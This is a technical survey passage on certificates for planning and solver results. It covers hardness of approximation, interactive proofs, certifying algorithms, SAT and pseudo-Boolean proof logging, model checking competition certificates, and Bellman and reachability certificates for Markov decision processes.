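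This is a gap argument, the usual way to prove hardness of approximation. It translates a hard yes-or-no problem into an optimisation problem whose optimum never falls between two widely separated values, so even a rough estimate of the optimum answers the original problem.

"Give up" is an artificial action, but the lift allows a similar argument. Suppose the floors are the *n* nodes of a graph in which every node has three edges, and for each edge, one passenger travels in each direction between its ends. There are 3*n* passengers, so counting gives a lower bound of 6*n* + *n* = 7*n*. The lift must revisit at least one end of every edge, and revisiting any set of floors that meets this condition is enough. The optimal plan length is therefore 7*n* + C, where C is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

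The PCP theorem (1992) implies that there are constants α < β and a polynomial-time translation from logical formulas to such graphs, with C ≤ α*n* if some assignment makes the formula true and C ≥ β*n* if none does. A certificate that every plan needs more than (7 + α)*n* actions therefore proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. If every lift task had a short certificate of a lower bound within a factor smaller than (7 + β)/(7 + α) of the optimum, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. Counting always gives a lower bound within a factor of 1.5, so the best factor that short certificates can guarantee in this domain lies between a constant slightly above 1 and 1.5.

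*Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, by Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger, classifies all the propositional domains of the first four International Planning Competitions by how closely a polynomial-time algorithm can approach the optimal plan length. The table gives the results from Helmert's thesis, which assume P ≠ NP.

| What polynomial time can guarantee | Domains |
|---|---|
| An optimal plan | Gripper, Movie, PSR, Schedule, two special cases of Promela |
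| Some constant factor, but not every factor above 1 | Blocksworld, Depots, Logistics, two simpler versions of Miconic-10, Satellite, Zenotravel |
| A factor that grows polynomially with the task, but no constant | Driverlog, Grid, Rovers |
| Nothing, because finding any plan is already too hard | FreeCell, the full version of Miconic-10, Mystery, MysteryPrime |
| Nothing, because the shortest plans can be exponentially long | Airport, Assembly, Promela in general |

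Pipesworld, a domain about pumping petroleum products through pipelines, is missing from the table. Finding a Pipesworld plan is also too hard, but Helmert left open whether these plans can be exponentially long. In Driverlog, Grid and Rovers, the hardness comes from actions that help with several goals at once. Choosing the fewest such actions is the set cover problem, which has no constant-factor approximation.

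A positive result in this table yields a certificate with almost no data. If a theorem guarantees that some fast algorithm always finds a plan costing at most *r* times the optimum in a domain, the checker can run that algorithm and divide the cost of its plan by *r* to get a lower bound on the optimal cost. The user then has to trust the theorem and confirm that the task belongs to the domain.

The negative results concern how hard it is to compute a good plan, but a lower bound that takes exponential time to find could still have a short certificate. A hardness proof also rules out short certificates (unless NP = coNP) only when it is a gap reduction like the one for the lift. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* reports a related result about heuristics. For every domain from these competitions that is NP-hard to optimise, P would equal NP if a polynomial-time heuristic always came within a constant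 of the true remaining cost. This rules out computing such close estimates in polynomial time unless P = NP, but leaves open whether a checker could confirm them when given a certificate.

### Where short certificates always exist

If the task lists all its states and transitions explicitly, a potential is a short certificate, since it has one number per state. The same is true whenever a small graph can replace the full state space. In Bylander's classification, this happens when every action has one precondition and the number of goals has a fixed limit. Each goal then depends on only one condition at a time, so a backward search never has to consider more than a fixed number of conditions at once.

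Schedule, a machine-shop domain, has a small graph for a different reason. Objects with the same current state and the same goal are interchangeable, so a state can be summarized by the number of objects of each kind. For a fixed set of kinds and machines, the number of these summaries is polynomial in the number of objects. But Helmert calculated that the running time for the competition's version grows roughly like *n* to the power 614,400, so a certificate of polynomial length can still be far too long to write down.

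Some planning tasks reduce to a linear program that always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Suppose *n* robots have to occupy *n* depots, one each, and never get in each other's way. The travel costs come from shortest paths, and pairing robots with depots at the lowest total cost is the assignment problem. Its dual assigns a number to each robot and each depot. A checker only has to confirm that, for every robot and depot, their two numbers add up to no more than the cost of the journey between them. The sum of all 2*n* numbers is then a lower bound on the total cost, and the best choice of numbers makes this bound equal to the cost of the best pairing.

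In other domains, a tight count of the unavoidable actions is enough. In Gripper, a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. For an even number *n* of balls, it needs *n* pick-ups, *n* drops, at least *n*/2 trips across and *n*/2 − 1 trips back. That makes at least 3*n* − 1 actions, and a simple plan uses exactly that many. For the version of Assembly that the competition used, Helmert gives a count that is off by at most a factor of two. Every plan must assign tools and incorporate parts, and a straightforward plan has no more actions of other types than of these.

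### Planning width

Tasks with bounded planning width seem to be another class with short certificates. IW(*k*) is a breadth-first search that keeps a new state only if it is the first to make some set of at most *k* variables true together. For a fixed *k*, it runs in time polynomial in the number of variables. If the task's width is at most *k*, it finds an optimal plan. If the width were known to be at most 2, a checker could run IW(2) and accept the answer as optimal.

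The width is hard to certify. Song, Umboh and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Planning Width* that deciding whether the width is at most *k* is coNP-complete for each fixed *k*, and PSPACE-complete if *k* is part of the input. For a fixed *k*, there is therefore always a short certificate that the width is above *k*. The checker must verify that the width is at most *k*, and there is not always a short certificate for that unless NP = coNP.

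*Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (Nguyen, November 2026) showed that knowing a task's only optimal plan hardly helps in approximating its width. The result covers the definitions of width that carry the guarantee for IW and the slightly different one that Song and colleagues used. Nguyen turns a logical formula and a number *m* into a task with exactly one optimal plan. This plan keeps *m* variables, called tags, true until it reaches a checkpoint, where a marker becomes true. Every other route to the checkpoint takes the same number of actions and involves choosing a truth assignment and one of the tags. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the marker is true on arrival but the chosen tag is false.

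The width depends on how many variables it takes to distinguish the optimal plan's state from the others at that depth. If some assignment satisfies the formula, then for each of the *m* tags there is a competing state that lacks it. The distinguishing set must therefore contain the marker and every tag, so the width is *m* + 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the marker alone is enough, and the width is 1. All the competing routes still reach the goal, but one action later. In the smallest example, with *m* = 2 and a formula that is a single variable, the task has 43 reachable states, an optimal plan of 12 actions and a width of 3.

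Since *m* can be proportional to the number of variables N, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound on the width that improves on the trivial bound N by more than a constant factor, unless P = NP. A certificate that the width is at most *m* would prove the formula unsatisfiable, so even very loose upper bounds on width do not always have short certificates, unless NP = coNP.

This does not make it hard to certify the plan's cost. Nguyen's certificate is a chain of variable sets that proves an upper bound on width. In these tasks, control variables record how far a route has got, and no action advances it by more than one step. A potential that counts the remaining steps is therefore a short proof that the supplied plan is optimal, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The result rules out one general way to obtain optimality certificates, and only in the worst case.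 Nguyen leaves open how often planning benchmarks contain such tasks.

### Letting the checker ask questions

These limits apply to a certificate that the checker reads on its own. In an interactive proof, the checker instead exchanges messages with a prover, an untrusted program with unlimited computing time, and chooses its questions at random. The checker must accept a true claim if the prover follows the protocol, and reject a false one with high probability whatever the prover does. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems that have such proofs with a polynomial-time checker, equals PSPACE. A polynomial-time checker can therefore verify any valid lower bound on plan cost this way, even if the bound has no short certificate.

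The method, which Shamir extended from work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, replaces logic with arithmetic. For example, the polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. The claim that three assignments satisfy "x or y" then becomes the claim that the polynomial's values at the four possible assignments add up to 3. All sums are modulo a prime, such as 101.

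1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends the result as a polynomial in x, which is x + 1. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It then picks a random x, say 10, where the polynomial equals 11.
2. The prover sends p(10, y) = 10 − 9y. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, and picks a random y, say 7.
3. The checker computes p(10, 7) itself and compares it with 10 − 63. Both are −53.

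A prover who claims a total of 2 has to send a wrong line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at least 100 of the 101 possible choices of x leave the prover with another false claim to defend. With a much larger prime, the prover's chance of escaping detection is negligible.

For plans of bounded length, a formula can describe the plans with fewer than L actions, and L is a valid lower bound when the number of satisfying assignments is zero. For PSPACE, the protocol starts by turning the recursion on halfway states into a formula that alternates "there is" and "for all". It then replaces both with arithmetic operations and uses extra rounds to keep the polynomials small enough to send.

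In the standard protocol, the prover must compute sums over exponentially many assignments, including those for states that a planner with a good heuristic would never visit. A transcript of the exchange also proves nothing to someone who did not choose the random numbers, because a prover who knew them in advance could have made up matching answers. The prover can instead compute the random choices from the messages with a cryptographic hash function. This produces a file that anyone can check, but its soundness depends on an assumption about the hash function.

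## Certifying algorithms and solvers that must show their proofs, 1995 to 2026

A certificate can be useful even without a guarantee that it will be short. Software developers first adopted certificates as a general rule because programs that implemented correct algorithms were giving wrong answers.

### A planarity test that failed

In 1991 Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher added a planarity test to LEDA, their library of graph algorithms. A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, and they took some days to find the bug. The algorithm had a proof of correctness, but the proof did not cover the code, which they had tested on only a few graphs.

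McConnell and colleagues tell this story in their survey and add others. The software Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 when asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2, and infinity when asked for the largest. In another case, the published algorithm was wrong too. Gutwenger and Mutzel implemented a known test for whether a graph stays connected after losing any two nodes, and found that it accepted some graphs that do not.

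Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way users can easily check. For a planar graph, the new version of the planarity test returned the order of the edges around each node. A checker can use this order to count the faces of the drawing and test Euler's formula for connected graphs, nodes + faces = edges + 2. For a non-planar graph, it returned a part of the graph that is a stretched copy of one of two small graphs that cannot be drawn without crossings. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains such a part, but users don't need the theorem to check an answer. The planarity module has about 900 lines of code, and its two checkers have 35 and 95 lines.

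In 1995, according to Mehlhorn's lecture slides, LEDA became the first large library to adopt this as a design principle.

### Input, output and witness

A certifying program takes an input x and returns an output y and a certificate w, called a witness. A checker reads x, y and w, and must accept them only if y is a correct output for x.

McConnell and colleagues add two requirements, which they deliberately leave informal. The witness must be easy to check, and it must be easy to prove that an accepted witness implies a correct output. The second requirement rules out using a complete record of the program's run as the witness. A checker can confirm that the program ran that way, but the record proves the answer correct only to someone who already knows that the program is correct. A bare log of an A* search would have the same weakness.

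The checker also needs its own copy of the input. For example, a sorting program may lose some entries and still produce output that is in order, so the checker must compare the output with the input.

Their introductory example is two-colouring, which asks whether each node of a graph can be coloured red or green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. If the answer is yes, the witness is a colouring, and the checker looks at each edge. If the answer is no, the witness is a cycle with an odd number of edges. Colours must alternate along a cycle, so on an odd cycle the first and last nodes would have the same colour even though an edge joins them.

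The standard algorithm needs only a small change to produce both kinds of witness. It colours one node red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, and records which node passed its colour on to which. If an edge joins two nodes of the same colour, the program follows the records back from both nodes until the two paths meet. The paths and the edge form an odd cycle.

Witnesses can also prove that a solution is the best possible. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes, and finding the largest one in a graph takes a complicated algorithm. The witness gives every node a number, such that each edge either touches a node numbered 1 or joins two nodes with the same number, 2 or higher. If nᵢ nodes have the number i, no matching has more than

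n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

edges, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each edge of a matching uses up either a node numbered 1 or two nodes with the same higher number. In a triangle, numbering every corner 2 gives ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, so no matching has two edges. Edmonds proved in 1965 that some numbering always gives exactly the size of the largest matching. LEDA's matching program has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

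### How many programs can be certifying

By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also proved that any deterministic program formally proved correct for every input has a certifying counterpart that is slower by at most a constant factor. The counterpart's witness consists of the program's text, the correctness proof and a record of the run. The checker verifies the proof and replays the run.

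According to the paper itself, this is not a practical method, since people want certificates mainly where proving the whole program correct is infeasible. For a planner, replaying the run would also take about as long as the original search.

Some programs are correct only for inputs that meet a precondition. For example, a program can show that a number is missing from a sorted list by pointing to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger. This is a proof only if the list is in order, and checking the order takes far longer than the search. The theorem still holds for such programs in a weaker form. The witness shows that either the output is correct or the input broke the precondition, but not which, and the program may run forever on a bad input.

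The definition sets no limit on the length of a witness. Several colleagues had suggested a polynomial limit on the witness's size and the checking time, but McConnell et al. rejected it because only problems in both NP and coNP could then have certifying algorithms. Such a limit would exclude optimal planning, unless NP equals PSPACE.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A SAT solver looks for truth values that satisfy a formula in propositional logic. The formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. Satisfying values are their own certificate, as a valid plan is. The answer "unsatisfiable" needs a proof because it is a claim about every possible assignment, just as a lower bound on plan cost is a claim about every possible plan.

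The triangle from the vertex cover example gives a small unsatisfiable formula. It states that a set of corners touches every edge but contains at most one corner:

1. a or b
2. b or c
3. a or c
4. not a or not b
5. not b or not c
6. not a or not c

Solvers keep a proof log by writing down each new clause that they learn from a dead end in the search. In DRAT, the usual format, a proof is a list of clauses to add and clauses to delete, and it ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. For most additions the checker uses a test called reverse unit propagation. It assumes that the new clause is false and follows the forced consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, the clause must be true. For the triangle, two added clauses are enough:

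- **Clause 7: a.** If a is false, clause 1 forces b and clause 3 forces c, which contradicts clause 5.
- **Clause 8: the empty clause.** Clause 7 makes a true, so clause 4 rules out b and clause 6 rules out c, which contradicts clause 2.

DRAT also allows a proof to add some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers need this to introduce new variables or discard symmetric cases. A proof can also delete clauses, which keeps the checker's list short. Deletions are safe in a proof of unsatisfiability because removing a clause never makes a formula harder to satisfy.

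A DRAT checker has to find the forced consequences itself, which can take a long time and requires elaborate code. An LRAT proof gives each added clause a hint that lists the clauses to use, in order. For example, the hint for clause 7 is "1, 3, 5". A separate program usually converts DRAT to LRAT. Users don't have to trust that program, because the checker rejects the proof if a hint is wrong.

The LRAT checker is then simple enough to be formally proved correct. Until 2011, according to his slides, Mehlhorn answered the question of who checks the checker by pointing to how simple checkers are. He and his colleagues later used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove checkers for LEDA's algorithms correct, including their C code. After such a proof, users no longer have to trust the solver or the checker's source code. They still have to trust the core of the proof assistant, the computer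 that runs the checker, the formal statement of what the checker is supposed to guarantee, and the translation of the original problem into clauses, unless it is also verified.

### Counting with cutting planes

Clauses are an awkward language for costs. VeriPB, a proof format and checker, instead uses linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, with whole-number coefficients. A clause such as "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The core of the format is the cutting planes proof system, which has three rules:

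- any variable or negated variable is at least 0;
- a proof may multiply known inequalities by positive whole numbers and add them;
- a proof may divide an inequality by a positive whole number and round every coefficient and the right-hand side up.

(The last rule expects an inequality with no negative coefficients, which is always possible with the help of negated variables.)

Linear duality already has the first two rules. Division is what closes gaps that multipliers alone cannot. For the triangle, the inequalities a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1 gave a bound of 1.5, while the smallest cover has two corners. A three-line derivation proves the exact bound:

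a + 2b + c ≥ 2 (add the first two inequalities)
2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3 (add the third)
a + b + c ≥ 2 (divide by 2 and round up)

Because the rounding happens inside the proof, later steps can build on it. With two separate triangles, rounding the final bound of 3 did not help, but adding the last line of each triangle's proof gives 4, the true optimum. If a fourth node d has an edge to each corner of one triangle, doubling that triangle's last line and adding the constraints for the three new edges gives 3a + 3b + 3c + 3d ≥ 7. Dividing by 3 and rounding up gives a bound of 3. Repeating this step for each further node proves the exact bound of n − 1 for a graph of n nodes with all possible edges, while the linear relaxation gives only n/2.

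To certify that a cover of cost 2 is optimal, a solver logs the cover and may then assume that any remaining solution costs at most 1. This assumption contradicts a + b + c ≥ 2, which completes the proof. VeriPB also accepts reverse unit propagation steps. Another rule, similar to the one in DRAT, allows a solver to add inequalities that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as they leave at least one solution as good as any they rule out.

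Oertel (2026), in *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization*, used this format for several kinds of solver so that they can share a single checker, and helped develop a formally verified version of that checker. The solvers can reason in other ways, but they have to write their steps as inequalities. Some planners have also written their steps this way since 2025.

### Certificates for integer programs

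General integer programs have variables that are not limited to 0 and 1, and their solvers work by branch and bound. The VIPR format stores such a run as a numbered list of inequalities in exact fractions. Each line is an assumption, a weighted sum of earlier lines, a rounded sum, or the result of merging two cases. The case split for the triangle looks like this:

1. Assume a ≤ 0. Adding the inequalities for the two edges at a gives 2a + b + c ≥ 2, and hence a + b + c ≥ 2.
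2. Assume a ≥ 1. Adding b + c ≥ 1 gives a + b + c ≥ 2.
3. Since a is a whole number, one of the two assumptions holds, so a + b + c ≥ 2 without any assumption.

The checker tracks which assumptions each line depends on, and the final bound must depend on none.

### What happened when competitions required proofs

The SAT Competition has required certificates of unsatisfiability since 2013, according to Helmert and Schindler in *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, write that the requirement has existed for "almost a decade". The dates probably differ because the rule did not reach every track at once. A single invalid certificate now disqualifies a solver from the main track.

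More detailed evidence comes from hardware model checking, where programs decide whether a digital circuit can ever reach a bad state. Helmert and Schindler stress how close this is to planning, since a run that reaches a bad state corresponds to a plan, and a proof of safety corresponds to a proof that no plan exists. In 2024 the organisers of the Hardware Model Checking Competition made certificates compulsory for its track on bit-level circuits. For an unsafe circuit, the certificate is a run that the checker can simulate. For a safe one, it is a second circuit that imitates the first and comes with an invariant that excludes all bad states. The checker verifies this certificate with five SAT solver queries and one quick test of the circuit's structure.

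Froleyks and colleagues, who include the organisers, report that participation rose to nine model checkers, from three at the previous competition in 2020. The increase slightly overstates participation under the rule, since three of the nine were variants of one program and another was a reference checker by one of the organisers. The best-known tool, abc, had dominated the track since 2008 but could not enter because it does not produce certificates.

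Of 1,536 certificates, 44 were invalid, and these came from four of the programs. One of the four, supercar, produced 20 of them, all supposed runs into a bad state. In eight of those 20 cases, other model checkers had proved that no such run exists, so supercar's answers were wrong as well as its certificates. Before the competition, the organisers had found many more errors by testing the entries on large numbers of random circuits. Every model checker produced invalid certificates at first, and the developers used the failing cases to repair their programs.

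Checking added 34 per cent to the total running time of the winner, ric3, and between 2 and 66 per cent to the others' times. The certificates for safe circuits were on average 1.74 times as large as the circuits (geometric mean). Producing them had no measurable effect on speed. The organisers also ran ric3 against the 2020 version of abc on the older hardware, and counted an answer from ric3 only if its certificate passed within the same hour.

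| Problem set | ric3, with checking | abc, without certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (324 problems) | 296 | 261 |
| 2024 (319 problems) | 242 | 227 |

Four years of research separate the two programs, so the comparison does not isolate the overhead of certificates. It does show that a solver could meet the requirement and still be faster than the one the requirement excluded.

The low overhead is an average over actual circuits and is not guaranteed, because the checker's SAT queries can be hard. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) collected difficult ones as test problems. In one case, MiniSat, an older SAT solver, needed more than ten hours for a single query about a certificate, although ric3 had solved the original problem in under fourteen minutes. The checker in the competition used a newer solver, Kissat, and always finished within its ten-hour limit. The checker's SAT solver must be trusted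 unless it also logs proofs, and Froleyks and colleagues name a fully verified checker as a goal.

The 2025 competition had similar results. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that in the bit-level tracks, 9 of 992 certificates of safety and 23 of 833 runs to bad states were incorrect. Checking took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours of solving. Six programs competed in the safety track, two fewer than the year before. The organisers also ran a version of abc outside the ranking. It solved 255 of the 330 safety problems, as many as the program in third place, but only 80 of its answers would have counted, because it gave no certificates for its 167 "safe" answers and eight of its runs to bad states were invalid.

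Other fields have moved more slowly. Froleyks and colleagues note that the organizers of the yearly evaluation of MaxSAT solvers, which look for the best solution rather than any solution, first asked for proofs in 2024. The competitions for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories still had no common standard for proofs.

### What the proofs cost

Writing a proof and checking it can take very different amounts of computation. In *Certifying Pareto Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), Jabs, Berg and colleagues added VeriPB proof logging to a solver for problems with several objectives to minimize. Such a problem rarely has a single best solution, so the solver looks for every combination of values in which no objective can be lowered without raising another. It returns one solution for each combination, and the proof must show that none is missing.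 In the paper's small example with two objectives, the combinations are (4, 8), (5, 6) and (6, 3).

VeriPB has no rule for problems with several objectives. Jabs and colleagues instead used a feature meant for handling symmetry, which lets a proof define when one solution is at least as good as another. They defined it as being no worse on every cost. For each solution found, the proof then excludes every solution that is no better on any cost, until none remain. An accepted proof guarantees a complete list only if its first step sets up this ordering and no later step changes it. VeriPB does not check this condition, so the user needs a second, very simple check.

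On 300 benchmark problems with two to five objectives, logging added 14 to 29 per cent to the solving time on average, depending on the algorithm. With logging, each algorithm failed on at most three of the problems it could otherwise solve within the one-hour limit. Checking took 19 to 48 times as long on average as solving with logging switched on. While preparing the experiments, the team also found bugs in the SAT solver and the VeriPB checker, which is a good reason to use a verified checker.

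*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, August 2026) proved Chvátal's conjecture for sets built from eight elements. The conjecture is that, in a family of sets that contains every subset of its members, a group in which every two sets overlap is never larger than the largest group whose sets all share one element. An exact version of the integer programming solver SCIP had already settled the eight-element case in about five days, but without a certificate. The estimated size of a certificate was more than a terabyte, too large for the VIPR checker.

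Looney and colleagues split the problem into 38 parts and obtained a VIPR certificate for each, 14 gigabytes in total. Producing the certificates slightly more than doubled the total computation time for solving, from 5.1 to 11.5 hours. Checking all 38 took 1,970 seconds, about 5 per cent of the 11.5 hours.

The certificates are so much smaller partly because they leave out the splitting. At each step, the partitioning program picks a set and creates two branches. One covers the families that contain the set, and the other excludes those families and any that differ from them only in the names of the elements. Looney and colleagues proved on paper that this splitting loses no counterexample, and a script confirmed from the logs that the 38 parts account for every branch. No certificate covers this reasoning, so the partitioning theorems, the program that writes out each part and the script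 must all still be trusted.

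## Plans under uncertainty and in continuous space

A classical planner is given the current state and the effect of every action. If an action can fail, no fixed sequence of actions is guaranteed to reach the goal, and the cost of a plan becomes an average over the possible outcomes.

### Costs that depend on chance

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, some of them goals, and a set of actions for each state. Taking action *a* in state *s* costs c(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). A planner for such a process returns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy's value at *s* is the expected total cost of following it from *s* to a goal. The optimal value function V* gives the lowest value that any policy achieves from each state.

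Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and it is always either at the depot or at the customer's gate.

| State | Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | long road | 3 | gate |
| depot | short road | 2 | gate or back at the depot, with probability ½ each |
| gate | ring and wait | 5 | delivered |
| gate | side door | 2 | delivered or back at the depot, with probability ½ each |

One policy takes the short road and then rings. The short road needs two attempts on average, which cost 4, so the policy costs 4 + 5 = 9 from the depot.

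To prove a lower bound, the planner supplies a function *h* that is zero at the goal and satisfies the Bellman inequality in every state and for every action:

h(s) ≤ c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) h(s′), summing over all s′.

This is the definition of a consistent heuristic, with an average over the possible next states in place of the single next state. Setting *h* to 7 at the depot and 4 at the gate passes all four tests:

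- long road: 7 ≤ 3 + 4 = 7
- short road: 7 ≤ 2 + ½·7 + ½·4 = 7.5
- ring and wait: 4 ≤ 5
- side door: 4 ≤ 2 + ½·7 = 5.5

Every policy therefore costs at least 7 from the depot, so the policy that costs 9 is at most 2 above the optimum. The values 8 and 5 also pass the tests and give a lower bound of 8, which is the cost of taking the long road and then ringing.

The inequality covers every policy because it can be applied repeatedly along a policy's run. After *n* steps, *h* at the start is at most the expected cost so far plus the expected *h* of the state the robot has reached. If the policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the second term shrinks to zero. If it does not, its expected cost is infinite, because every action here costs at least 2. The argument also covers policies that choose actions at random or use the robot's history.

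The policy's own cost also needs evidence. A validator can run a classical plan once to find its cost, but one run of this policy may cost 7 and another 17. A second function *g* gives an upper bound on the average cost. If g(s) is at least the cost of the policy's action in *s* plus the average of *g* over the next states, then the policy costs at most g(s) on average from *s*. For the policy that costs 9, the values 9 and 5 satisfy this condition with equality.

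### Why value iteration can stop at a wrong answer

The usual way to compute V* is value iteration. It starts from a guess, often zero everywhere, and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the smallest right-hand side of the Bellman inequality over all actions. Most programs stop when a round changes no value by more than a small tolerance.

A small change between rounds of value iteration does not show that the values are close to V*. Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, give a family of examples like this one. A robot must complete 20 steps in a row. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability ½, and a failure sends the robot back to the first step. Only attempts at the last step have a cost, which is ½ each. The robot needs two such attempts on average, so the expected cost is 1 from every state. With a tolerance of one millionth,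 value iteration stops after 20 rounds and gives the first state a value of about 0.000001. This value covers only the first 20 attempts, and the robot almost never reaches the last step that soon.

This mistake has occurred in widely used software. Baier and colleagues report that, on a process with 41 states where the correct probability is 0.5, the model checkers PRISM and MRMC returned about 0.1943 and 0, respectively.

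Interval iteration runs the same update from two starting points, one known to be too low and the other too high. The update preserves order, so V* stays between the two results, and the program stops when they are close enough. The table shows this for the delivery robot, with zero as the lower start and the policy that costs 9 as the upper start.

| Round | Depot, lower | Gate, lower | Depot, upper | Gate, upper |
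|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 4.75 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Every row is a certificate. After round 4, for example, the lower values 6.75 and 4.75 satisfy the Bellman inequality, which proves that a policy costing 8 is at most 1.25 above the optimum.

The two runs may fail to meet if the robot can stay somewhere forever at no cost, because waiting then gives the equation V = V, which any number satisfies. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, deal with this for reachability, the problem of computing the probability of reaching a target. They merge the groups of states in which a policy can remain forever, and prove that the merged process has only one solution. For probabilities, the two runs can start at 0 and 1. Costs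 have no obvious upper limit, so Baier and colleagues compute one from bounds on how often an execution can return to the same state.

Discounting makes it easier to decide when to stop value iteration. If each step into the future multiplies costs by a factor γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the last round changed no state's value by more than δ, the remaining error is at most δγ/(1 − γ), which is 19δ when γ = 0.95. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) studies stopping rules whose tolerance can differ from state to state. Their guarantees hold only while the system stays within the set of states where the program tested the rule.

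### Certificates for reaching a target

Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, derived certificates for reachability from Farkas' lemma, the result behind linear programming duality. For example, a state might have two actions, "gamble" and "walk". "Gamble" leads to the target, to a trap or back to the same state, with probability ⅓ each. "Walk" always leads to the target. A policy that always gambles ends up in the target or the trap with equal probability, so the lowest probability of reaching the target under any policy is ½.

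A certificate for a claim about all policies assigns a number *z*(*s*) to each state *s*. Suppose *z* is 1 at the target and 0 in the trap, and *z*(*s*) at every other state is at most the average of *z* over the next states for every action. Then every policy reaches the target from *s* with probability at least *z*(*s*). Here *z* = ½ satisfies this condition, because ½ ≤ ⅓ + ⅓·½ for gambling and ½ ≤ 1 for walking. Reversing the inequalities gives an upper bound for all policies.

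To prove that a policy with a given property exists, the planner supplies one number for each state-action pair, which can be read as the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. For example, to prove that some policy reaches the target with probability at most ½, the planner supplies 3/2 for gambling and 0 for walking. Each gamble has a ⅔ chance of leaving the state, so the expected number of departures is 3/2 · ⅔ = 1, which matches the robot's single start there. Each gamble has a ⅓ chance of reaching the target, so the policy reaches it with probability 3/2 · ⅓ = ½, which is within the claimed bound.

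These certificates are valid only if every policy eventually reaches the target or a trap. If we add a third action, "wait", that always leads back to the same state, the value z = ½ still passes, because the inequality for waiting only compares the state's value with itself (½ ≤ ½). But a policy that waits forever reaches the target with probability 0.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, close this loophole with ranks. The target has rank 0, and every other state has a positive whole number or infinity. To accept a lower bound for all policies, the checker also tests that:

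- whichever action a policy takes in a state of finite rank, at least one possible next state has a lower rank;
- every state with a positive *z* has a finite rank.

Waiting fails the first test because its only next state has the same rank. From a state of rank *k*, every policy has some chance of reaching the target within *k* steps, so no policy can stay forever among states with positive values. A lower bound on the best policy's probability requires only one suitable action in each state to make such progress.

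Upper bounds on reachability need no ranks. But for costs, if a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost, a finite lower bound needs only the Bellman inequality, while an upper bound needs ranks to rule out endless zero-cost loops. In the delivery example, the positive costs already rule them out.

The certificate for a bound contains one number per state and, where necessary, one rank per state, so it grows with the number of states, which can be exponential in the length of a compact description. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. The checker finished within a few seconds on processes with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds on those with up to a million. Much of that time was spent reading the files. Computing certificates with an exact algorithm typically took at most twice as long as solving without them, and the verified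 check roughly doubled the running time again.

Together, the paper's best exact and approximate methods certified 396 benchmark problems, about nine in ten. For problems with more than ten million states, producing a certificate usually took longer than the 15-minute limit. The program that builds the process from its higher-level description is not verified, so users still have to trust it.

### What rounding does to a certificate

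Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, so they round after each operation. Hartmanns (2021) warns in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that rounding errors can accumulate and interact in ways that are hard to predict. These errors matter especially for a Bellman certificate because its inequalities become equalities at the optimum. For example, if rounding raises the depot's value from 8 to 8.0000001 while the gate's stays at 5, the test for the long road fails, and a checker that uses exact fractions correctly rejects the certificate.

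In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, ordinary interval iteration produced many such invalid certificates. One remedy is to round down in the lower run and up in the upper run. Hartmanns used this to make fast model checking correct, though it slowed convergence in some cases. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried a smoother update, which moves each value only part of the way to its new one. This tends to leave some slack in the inequalities to absorb rounding errors. Combining the two remedies gave the best results among their floating-point methods.

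Another option is to verify the solver. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) proved an implementation of interval iteration correct down to low-level code, including the rounding. Its bounds are valid whenever the input is well-formed. On 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states, it was about as fast as unverified programs and always finished within ten minutes. These problems are larger than most that the certificate method could handle, though the two experiments used different problems and machines.

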